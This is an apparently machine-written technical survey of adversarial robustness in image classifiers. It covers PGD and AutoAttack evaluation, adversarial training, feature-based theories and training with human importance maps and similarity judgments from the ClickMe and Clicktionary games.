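# Supervising vision models with human attention maps and perceptual similarity judgments

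## Adversarial examples and the case for human supervision

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, such as "golden retriever" or "garbage truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training on labelled photographs sets the values of these parameters. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 91% as the best published accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories. Classifiers also make a kind of mistake that people do not. A change to the pixels that is too faint for a person to notice, but computed to mislead the classifier, can make it mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example.

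One of several explanations for adversarial examples is that a label gives only the object's name, so a network can rely on any pattern that goes with that name, including patterns no person would use. If this is right, collecting more than names from people might be a remedy. Judging whether it works takes care, partly because tests of robustness are easy to get wrong and partly because "robust" has more than one meaning.

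### How training works, and how an attack works

A classifier takes the pixel values x of an image and computes one score, or logit, z for each category. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of category i is p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Training then penalises the network by the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct category y:

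L(x, y) = −log p_y

The loss is 0 when the network gives the correct category a probability of 1, about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01. The training program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over all the training images. Because the formula doesn't include how the network arrives at its answer, the network can learn to use any pattern that raises p_y on those images.

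An attack uses the same calculus on the other set of numbers. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, the input gradient, in order to push the loss up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

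Here ε is the attacker's budget, and the condition confines the changed image to an "ℓ_p ball" around the original. The value of p determines how the size of a change is measured. With p = ∞, only the largest change to any single colour value counts. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to four steps each. With p = 2, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one value leaves less of the budget for the others. Suppose the attacker has an ℓ_2 budget of 0.5 (with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1) on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. The attacker could use all of it to change one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 values at a little over two steps each.

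The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite the name climbs the loss:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point inside the ball.
2. Compute the input gradient there.
3. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss. For an ℓ_∞ ball, every colour value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its derivative.
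4. If the result lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat from step 2, often a hundred times or more.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much these maxima differ by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

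### Why a weak attack misleads

Accuracy under an attack such as PGD is an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, because an image counts as correctly classified whenever the attack finds no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, even if one exists.

The second possibility proved common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which leaves adversarial examples in place but corrupts the gradients used to find them. Some defences used operations that have no derivative, while others used randomness or computations so deep that the gradient exploded or vanished. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the last one partially. They also listed warning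 signs of gradient masking, such as a single-step attack beating a many-step one, or random guessing finding adversarial examples that gradient descent does not.

Masking can also arise in a network with no unusual components. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, pointed out that multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant changes none of its decisions but drives p_y so close to one that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to follow. They proposed AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision,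 and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD alone, but 0% under the full AutoAttack ensemble. Across 49 published models without a random component, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. AutoAttack is still only a minimum standard. RobustBench, the public leaderboard built around it, lists a CIFAR-10 model with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack tailored to that model.

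This matters for human supervision because one way to use data about where people look is to train the input gradient to resemble those data, and PGD follows that gradient. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) had to leave out an entire family of seven networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack would not run on them. They attributed this to altered or masked gradients and suspected that earlier reports of the family's robustness were too high.

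### Adversarial training, the standard of comparison

The two defences that did not depend on masking in the 2018 review were both forms of adversarial training. The idea is to put the attacker's maximisation inside the training loop:

minimise over the parameters: the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, the training program runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes the computation needed to repeat the attack at every update as a serious obstacle to using larger models and datasets.

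Models have become more robust anyway. In 2020 the one ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested at an ℓ_∞ budget of 4/255 classified 63.4% of unmodified images correctly and 27.6% under AutoAttack. For Swin-L, a large transformer network and the strongest of the four classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), the corresponding figures are 79.7% and 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images. Those scores are at the top of the range, and the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models that Bunzel compiled average 73.12% on unmodified images and 46.69% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

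Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images. Bunzel compared each of the 30 models with the published accuracy of the same architecture under ordinary training and found an average loss of 8.5 percentage points, though one model was slightly more accurate. The protection is also partly specific to the kind of perturbation used in training. Athalye and colleagues cite evidence that a network trained only on ℓ_∞ perturbations has limited resistance to perturbations measured by other norms.

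It is more useful to compare a method that uses human data with adversarial training at the same budget, or with adversarial training plus the human data, than with an ordinarily trained network. Beating an ordinarily trained network under attack means little, since such a network often has almost no accuracy left.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that ordinary training leaves networks vulnerable because the patterns that fool them are often real regularities in the data. On this account, photographs contain both robust and non-robust features. Robust features still predict the label after a small perturbation. Non-robust features predict it on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse their association with it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023),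 which disputes this account, describes robust features as tending to contain recognisable edges and combinations of colour, and non-robust ones as looking like noise. Ilyas and colleagues supported their proposal with a mathematical model and two experiments in which they rebuilt the training set but kept the training method the same.

In the first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the training image. The new image kept the training image's label and should contain the features that the robust network used, but little else that predicts the label. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each dataset without adversarial training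 and tested them on the normal CIFAR-10 test images under ℓ_2 attacks.

| Training | Unmodified images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%, still well short of what adversarial training achieves. The method also relied on a network that had already gone through adversarial training to identify which features to keep.

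The second experiment did the opposite and left only the non-robust features useful. Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong category for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that category, and then relabelled it with that category. To a person the new dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". If the perturbations were meaningless, a network trained on this dataset should fail on normal, correctly labelled images. With wrong categories chosen at random, it reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad categories. A harder variant assigned each category its own fixed wrong category, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

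These results are hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial perturbations are mere quirks of one network. However, a follow-up cited by Ilyas and colleagues found that a little robust information leaks into the randomly relabelled images, which would inflate the 63.3% result. Leakage much less plausibly explains the result with the fixed mapping. Another researcher constructed adversarial examples that carry no usable features, so the feature-based account may not cover every case. Robust and non-robust features are also less cleanly separated than their names suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that many non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with meaningful ones, while others pick up dataset artefacts unrelated to the object.

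### What the labels leave open

Suppose ear shape and a faint texture both predict the label "cat" in the training images. Training with cross-entropy encourages the network to use both, and adding more class labels does not help as long as both patterns keep predicting them. A preference for the ears has to come from something other than class labels. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that robust and interpretable models will require "explicitly encoding *human priors* into the training process".

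Adversarial training already does this in a crude form. Someone decides that people do not care about changes smaller than 4/255, and training discourages the network from using anything that such changes can reverse. The rule is the same for every image and every pixel. Human supervision, in the sense used here, means replacing or supplementing that rule with data from actual people, and researchers have tried three main sources:

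- Human importance maps record, for each location in an image, how often people chose it as useful for recognising the object.
- Similarity judgments record which of several images people find most alike, or which one they pick as the odd one out.
- Examples that people write or construct to fool a particular model show where its decisions differ from theirs, and can go back into its training set.

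The argument from features supports the need for some outside information, but it does not establish that any of these three carries the right information. An importance map, for example, marks a place, and a non-robust texture can be on the same ears that people point to. McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, suggested that models of human attention might improve robustness, reasoning that adversarial images do not fool people the way they fool networks. They did not test this proposal with an experiment, but it is a fair statement of the hope behind the whole line of work.

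### Three outcomes to keep apart

Attack robustness is accuracy under deliberately optimised perturbations, or the size of perturbation needed to cause an error. Natural-shift robustness is accuracy on unmodified photographs that differ from the training data or are unusually hard. Agreement with people is how closely a model's choices, including its errors, match human ones. Papers on human supervision sometimes report a gain in one of these as if it were a gain in all three, so it helps to examine how a single method affects each. Adversarial training is the obvious candidate because it undoubtedly improves attack robustness.

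A common test for natural shift is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They collected ordinary photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, discarded those that a standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly or nearly so, and chose clear pictures by hand from the rest. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The set has 7,500 images in 200 categories. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%, while DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2%. Adversarial training made performance on these images worse. It enforces stability only within a tiny ball around each training image, and a dragonfly at a strange angle against a cluttered background lies far outside every such ball.

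How closely adversarially trained networks agree with people is less settled, because the answer depends on the measure. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that the input gradients of these networks line up much better with what people see as the object than those of ordinary networks. Reznik and colleagues tested category choices instead. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority vote of other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The classifiers had to average one half, because on every picture one of the pair matched the person's choice and the other did not. One classifier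 could still have matched people more often than the others, but none clearly did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which Reznik and colleagues did not use to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate. They matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time.

Conversely, agreement with human labels on unmodified images does not guarantee any agreement under worst-case perturbations of those images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gives the human label for 95% of unmodified test images but for none of them under an ℓ_2 attack of size 0.5.

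## What theory says about human priors and robustness

The limit on how much an attacker can change an image is set using some measure of distance between images. A trained classifier implicitly defines another, because some pixel changes affect its scores much more than others. Much of the theory of adversarial examples studies what happens when these two measures disagree, and whether information from people could bring them closer together.

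### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues worked this out in a model with only two categories, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of feature values that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution:

x ~ N(y·μ, Σ)

Here μ is the average input of category +1, −μ is the average input of category −1, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how widely inputs scatter around their average in each direction. Ordinary training estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the training data most probable. The resulting classifier computes a weighted sum and looks at its sign:

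prediction = sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

If the features vary independently, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance, so a feature with a tiny mean can get a very large weight if it hardly varies. In effect, the classifier measures distance in units of the data's scatter. This is the Mahalanobis distance, √((a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b)). The attacker's ℓ_2 norm doesn't depend on scatter, so a change of 0.1 counts the same in every direction.

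In this model, vulnerability is exactly the mismatch between the two measures. Ilyas and colleagues let the attacker choose any perturbation but charged a price C for its size. The attack then raises the ordinary classifier's loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. A direction with variance s contributes (Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1 to this total. That is close to zero when s is large, and it grows without limit as s shrinks towards 1/C. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when every direction has the same variance, so that the data's metric and the ℓ_2 metric agree up to scale.

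Robust learning replaces the likelihood of each input with its worst value inside an ℓ_2 ball of radius ε. The learned mean stays the same, but the learned covariance becomes

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

where λ is a positive number that shrinks as ε grows. With no attacker, 1/λ is zero and the formula gives back Σ. A larger budget mixes in more of the identity matrix, so the classifier treats every feature as noisier than it is. This hardly affects a feature that was noisy anyway, but it takes most of the weight away from a faint, precise one. (The theorem covers budgets up to some limit, and a slightly relaxed version of the problem.)

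### An example with two features

Suppose feature A averages ±1, depending on the category, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Feature B averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the two vary independently. A might be the shape of an animal's ears and B a faint texture. B predicts the category better, because its average lies five standard deviations from zero and A's lies only two. But an attacker can reverse B with a change a tenth as large as the one needed to reverse A.

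The optimal weights are 1/0.5² = 4 for A and 0.1/0.02² = 250 for B. A typical input of category +1, with A = 1 and B = 0.1, gets a score of 4 + 25 = 29. The shortest perturbation that brings this score to zero is parallel to the weight vector and has length 29/√(4² + 250²), or about 0.12. It changes B almost exclusively, from 0.1 to −0.016, while A only drops to 0.998, so someone who judges by the ears would see no change.

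A classifier that uses A alone needs a perturbation of 1.0 before it errs on the same input. It pays for this on unmodified inputs, where it is right 97.7% of the time and the optimal classifier errs about four times in a hundred million. Putting values of 1/λ into the formula for Σ_r gives classifiers in between:

| Classifier | Weight on B relative to A | Perturbation that flips a typical input | Accuracy, unmodified inputs |
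|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 62.5 | 0.12 | almost 100% |
| Robust, 1/λ = 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.50 | 99.2% |
| Robust, 1/λ = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 98.1% |
| A alone | 0 | 1.00 | 97.7% |

The first step is cheap: less than one percentage point of accuracy buys a fourfold increase in the perturbation needed.

Ilyas and colleagues call robust training a prior in this sense. A person who knew that ears matter and texture doesn't could specify the last row directly. Adversarial training gets close to that row without any information about ears, because it penalises every feature of small amplitude. The two kinds of prior would differ if people relied on some faint pattern, because adversarial training would suppress that pattern, while human data could preserve it.

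How much accuracy a classifier must give up to be robust depends on the data. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case with one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak features that an ℓ_∞ attacker can reverse. They proved that a classifier with error rate e on unmodified inputs has at most p/(1 − p) × e accuracy under attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on unmodified inputs keeps at most 19% accuracy under attack. Ilyas and colleagues, however, give a distribution on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one. On data like that, a prior that led training to the robust classifier would not reduce accuracy.

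In both models, attacks work by reversing features. Some attacks work differently, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. Information about which features people use has no obvious bearing on these bugs.

### Estimating the distance to the boundary

Real networks are not linear, but the calculation that gave 0.12 carries over approximately. Let z_i be the score of the category the network picks, z_j the score of a rival, and g(x) = z_i(x) − z_j(x) the gap between them. The decision changes when the gap reaches zero. For a small perturbation δ,

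g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

For a given ℓ_2 length, the gap closes fastest when δ points directly against the gradient ∇g, and it then falls by ‖δ‖_2 × ‖∇g‖_2. Setting the result to zero gives

distance ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_2

and the smallest such value over all rivals estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary. Under an ℓ_∞ budget every pixel can move by the full amount at once, so the denominator becomes the ℓ_1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.

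Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, showed that the ℓ_2 formula is exact if the scores are affine functions of the pixels all the way to the decision boundary. In practice, the region where the scores are affine is usually too small to reach the boundary. They still found the estimate fairly realistic when they compared it with the perturbations that attacks found on ImageNet.

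### What an importance map leaves open

In the formula, robustness depends on the gap and the length of its gradient. Many losses that compare a saliency map with a human importance map, including the neural harmonizer's, first rescale both maps because they come in different units. This discards the gradient's length. For example, two networks might both have a gap of 2 on an image, with gradients that point the same way but have lengths of 2 and 200. Their rescaled maps are identical, so their losses are too, but their estimated distances are 1 and 0.01.

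This argument applies only to non-linear networks. In a linear classifier without a constant term, the gap equals the dot product of the image and the gradient, so for a given image the gradient's direction determines the ratio of the gap to the gradient's length. A non-linear network's scores can curve between training images, in which case the gradient's direction at one point implies little about this ratio.

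The length of the loss gradient matters a great deal in practice. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured its average ℓ_1 norm on ImageNet. For Swin-B, a transformer, it was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. They then trained a Swin-B with a penalty on this norm, using no perturbed images, human data or preferred gradient direction. It reached 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training, and the two models were about equally accurate on unmodified images. The penalty works well only in networks built from smooth functions, which may be why earlier attempts had disappointing results. If a method uses human maps and also shortens the gradient, researchers therefore have to show that the maps contributed something.

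The second problem is that a map marks a place and not a pattern. In the example, let A and B occupy the same two pixels on the ear, with A proportional to their sum and B to their difference:

A = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, B = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

This only rotates the axes, so ℓ_2 distances don't change. The optimal classifier's pixel weights are now proportional to 254 and −246, while the classifier that uses only A has equal weights. Saliency maps usually show absolute values, which, rescaled to sum to one, are (0.508, 0.492) for the optimal classifier and (0.5, 0.5) for the other. A human importance map of the ear would fit both almost perfectly, though one classifier tolerates more than eight times the perturbation of the other.

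The signs of the weights would distinguish the two classifiers, since one adds the two pixels and the other mostly subtracts them. But people who mark important regions don't indicate whether each pixel's weight should be positive or negative.

Location can still carry some useful information. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made networks significantly more robust on ImageNet by training their gradients to concentrate on each image's edges, without penalizing the gradient norm. That constraint needs no human data, though, since a program can find the edges.

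Maps should help when the fragile pattern lies in the background, because location then separates it from the object. The formula puts a rough limit on this benefit. If the gradient is spread evenly over an image, and training confines it to the quarter that people marked without changing the gap or the gradient inside that quarter, the ℓ_1 norm falls to a quarter and the ℓ_2 norm to a half. The tolerated perturbation then grows fourfold or twofold, depending on the norm. By comparison, adversarial training made the loss gradient of Swin-B, a related quantity, about a hundred times smaller.

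One way around the length problem is to use the attention map to set penalties. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) showed that, to first order, training against perturbations limited in one norm amounts to penalising the gradient in a matching norm. Their scheme penalises the gradient more heavily where experts did not look. On bird photographs with experts' gaze maps, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the gradient and gaze maps rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. They did not report accuracy under attack for this experiment. The theory gives a reason for caution about it, because they improved the match by making the penalty negative on the most important pixels, which encourages large gradients there.

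### Do human-looking gradients cause robustness?

If robust networks have gradients that make sense to people, called perceptually aligned gradients, then training for such gradients might produce robustness. Tsipras and colleagues found these gradients in adversarially trained networks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them under randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, so they are not limited to one training method.

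The Gaussian model explains this direction of the link. In the two-feature example, the gradient of the optimal classifier is at 83 degrees to the line joining the two category averages, so following it changes almost only the texture. For the classifier that uses only A, the angle is 6 degrees, so following the gradient turns a typical member of one category into a typical member of the other.

The reverse claim, that perceptually aligned gradients imply robustness, is more doubtful. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks of different strengths. A network trained at only 1/255 already had gradients that matched the image, yet it kept just 4.5% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, while a network trained at 8/255 kept 47.4%. Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust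 Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, took this to show that such gradients do not guarantee robustness. That is right, but the weakly trained network was still much more robust than an ordinary one. At 4/255 it kept 34.3% accuracy, compared with 0.01% for the ordinary network. A little robustness seems to be enough to make gradients match the image, and more of it then seems to change their appearance less than it changes accuracy under attack.

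Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. They proved that, for very small random noise, a network's gradient lies along this surface to the same degree that the network is less sensitive to changes leading off it. Both quantities are ratios, so the theorem, like a rescaled map, does not constrain the gradient's length. A network could have a gradient exactly along the surface and still be extremely sensitive in that direction. In their experiments, the match with human-looking gradients (taken from an image generator) rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level, and then declined as the networks lost accuracy.

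Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, ran the direct test. To the cross-entropy they added, for every category t, a term

1 − cos(∇z_t(x), target_t(x))

which depends on the direction of the gradient and not on its length. The network never saw a perturbed image. Three of the targets simply pointed from the current image towards an example of category t: one fixed training image, the average of all its training images, or the nearest one. The fourth came from a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step, and showed how to make the image look more like category t. The results below are for ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

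| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ_2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ_∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: category average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ_2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ_∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

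These are substantial gains, though adversarial training against the matching norm still does better and loses less accuracy on unmodified images. On STL, however, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets reached 66.0% accuracy under the ℓ_2 attack, compared with 46.0% for ℓ_2 adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, they reached 25.2%, compared with 2.4% for ordinary training. Adding the term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised ℓ_∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.5% to 45.8%.

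A loss that ignores the gradient's length can still have this effect, partly because matching the gradient's direction over a whole region is a much stronger constraint than matching it at one point. If the gradient of z_t points towards the same image r throughout a region, then z_t can depend only on the distance to r. The network then does something like template comparison, and its score cannot change sharply in an unrelated direction. The loss enforces the match only at training images and doesn't guarantee it elsewhere, but Ganz and colleagues observed that it carried over to other points. The normalisation argument therefore shows what a map loss fails to enforce, but it does not prove that such a loss can never help.

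It is harder to attribute the robustness to gradients that look meaningful to people. None of the four targets came from people, and the one that averages thousands of training images is a blur. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye, and their evidence that more alignment brings more robustness comes from increasing the weight of the extra loss term, which also makes the term a stronger general constraint on the network. The experiment is good evidence that training signed, category-specific gradient directions can cause robustness. Human importance maps contain neither signs nor a direction for each rival category, so these gains don't support training on such maps.

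### What similarity judgments can constrain

A similarity judgment works on distances between images and does not involve gradients at all. Suppose a network turns each image a into a list of internal values f(a), and a person says that a looks more like b than like c. Training then asks for

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ < ‖f(a) − f(c)‖

A similarity judgment can carry information that labels lack. In the two-feature example, suppose image a has A = 0.2 and B = 0.1, b has A = 0.1 and B = −0.1, and c has A = 1.2 and B = 0.1. Someone who compares the ears (A) picks b as more similar to a. The data's own metric puts b about ten units from a and c only two, because it weights the tiny difference in texture (B) heavily. The judgment contradicts that metric, and training a linear model on it would lower the weight of B everywhere, including near perturbed images. Such cases are uncommon, though, because they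 need two images with similar ears and different labels.

A neural network can satisfy the judgment at a, b and c and behave differently between them. The attack in the example moves B to −0.016, which is 5.8 standard deviations from the average of the image's own category and 4.2 from the other category's average. Natural images almost never have such a value, so no set of judgments about them includes one. Srinivas and colleagues make the same point about labels, arguing that the best possible classifier is undefined away from the manifold of natural images because no category produces images there. Judgments about natural images also fix only the order of distances, so multiplying f by a thousand still satisfies all of them.

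In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how widely images can vary while a network still confidently assigns them to the same category. They repeatedly started from random noise and changed the pixels until the network assigned the image to a chosen category with more than 90% confidence, then counted the directions in which the accepted images varied appreciably. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, whereas natural images of one category vary in about 10. The researchers showed in a simplified geometric model that this makes a network fragile, because the more dimensions the set of accepted images fills, the closer any given image lies to it.

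Richer supervision does not seem to fix this. Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with text. The images it accepted as a bedroom looked like noise and varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Replacing the description with gibberish gave an indistinguishable result. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the number of dimensions fell as accuracy under attack rose, down to about 250 for the most robust network. The 90% confidence threshold may exaggerate that trend, since robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to images they classify correctly. The trend is also a correlation, and none of these networks was trained to reduce the number of dimensions.

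The theory therefore predicts that training on human judgments about natural images will bring a network's distances between those images closer to human ones, and may help with unusual photographs, but will do little against an optimised attack. The prediction changes if people also judge perturbed images. If they judge that x + δ looks more like x than any other photograph does, that judgment constrains the network on the kind of input an attacker uses. But it covers only that perturbation, and the attacker can compute a new one for the retrained network. When a change is too faint to see, the judgment is known in advance, and adversarial training already supplies it without human data. Human judgments add most when a change is visible and its ℓ_p norm doesn't reflect how much it matters to people.

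## How the human data are collected and how reliable they are

Importance maps for ImageNet photographs come mainly from two online games built by one laboratory at Brown University. Similarity judgments come from several unrelated projects, which asked people different questions about different kinds of images.

### Clicktionary, a game for two people

Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, introduced a game called Clicktionary. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph of 300 by 300 pixels. The other, the student, sees a blank square and a box to type in. A round goes like this:

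1. The teacher picks a starting point and clicks. From then on the game drops an 18-by-18-pixel "bubble" under the cursor every 50 to 300 milliseconds. The teacher can steer the trail but can't stop it.
2. The part of the photograph under each bubble appears on the student's square.
3. The student types guesses. "Dog" is good enough for a border collie.
4. The round ends with a correct guess, or when the student skips the image, which costs the pair as much as 100 bubbles. The players then swap roles.

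Pairs of players score better with fewer bubbles, so teachers have a reason to start with the most informative part of the image. Each bubble must be close to the previous one, which keeps teachers from scattering bubbles across the whole image. An image's importance map is the average number of bubbles at each pixel across all pairs of players. On glasses, for example, teachers placed more bubbles on the frame than on the lenses.

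To measure how well people agree, Linsley and colleagues split the players into two random groups and compared the groups' average maps by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation averaged 0.88 in an experiment with 46 people, 0.79 in one with 14 and 0.85 in one with 12. The first two experiments shared ten images, and their maps for these images correlated at 0.55. Pairs of players that needed few bubbles produced more concentrated maps than slower pairs and agreed with each other more (0.94 against 0.89 in the largest experiment), so the average map blends somewhat different strategies.

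Clicktionary produced maps for 200 ImageNet images. The laboratory could not take it much further, because every game needed two people online at once.

### ClickMe, a game against a network

In *Learning What and Where to Attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) replaced the student with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. The player sees a photograph labelled with its category and paints the parts that matter most for recognising the object. The network receives a version that shows only the painted parts, slightly enlarged to make recognition easier. The round ends when the correct category is among the network's top five predictions, or after 7 seconds. Faster recognition earns more points, and the top scorers in 25 contests won gift cards.

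Between February and September 2017, 1,235 players painted an average of 380 images each. They produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet images, or about 2.4 maps per image. Linsley and colleagues used all of these maps, including those from rounds that ran the full 7 seconds without the network recognising the object. They report that 47% of rounds timed out in this way, but their appendix says that the network recognised 47% of images. The 200 most active players succeeded in about 54% of their rounds, which fits the first description better. Under either description, about half the maps come from rounds that timed out.

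After some blurring to smooth out the trails, maps from two random players who painted the same image correlated at 0.58, compared with 0.18 for two players who painted different images. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, later computed a split-half agreement of 0.66 for the ClickMe images that belong to ImageNet's validation set. They consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable, partly because more people painted each image, with 23 pairs painting every image in the largest Clicktionary experiment.

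The 0.18 between unrelated images arises because photographers put the object in the middle, so people paint the middle. Fel and colleagues tested how well this alone predicts the maps by averaging all the ClickMe maps into one and using it as the prediction for every image. Of the 84 networks whose saliency maps they compared with it, only 42 did better. A fixed blob in the centre of the frame therefore agrees with people about as well as the typical network does. This is a problem for anyone who trains on the maps, because a network could raise its score considerably by learning to prefer the centre, without learning to look at features such as ears or wheels.

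### Could the network have shaped the maps?

The network in the game was VGG16, an older image classifier that is as prone to relying on non-robust features as any other. If players had gradually learned what VGG16 responds to, the maps would reflect that instead of what people find important, and training on them would be circular.

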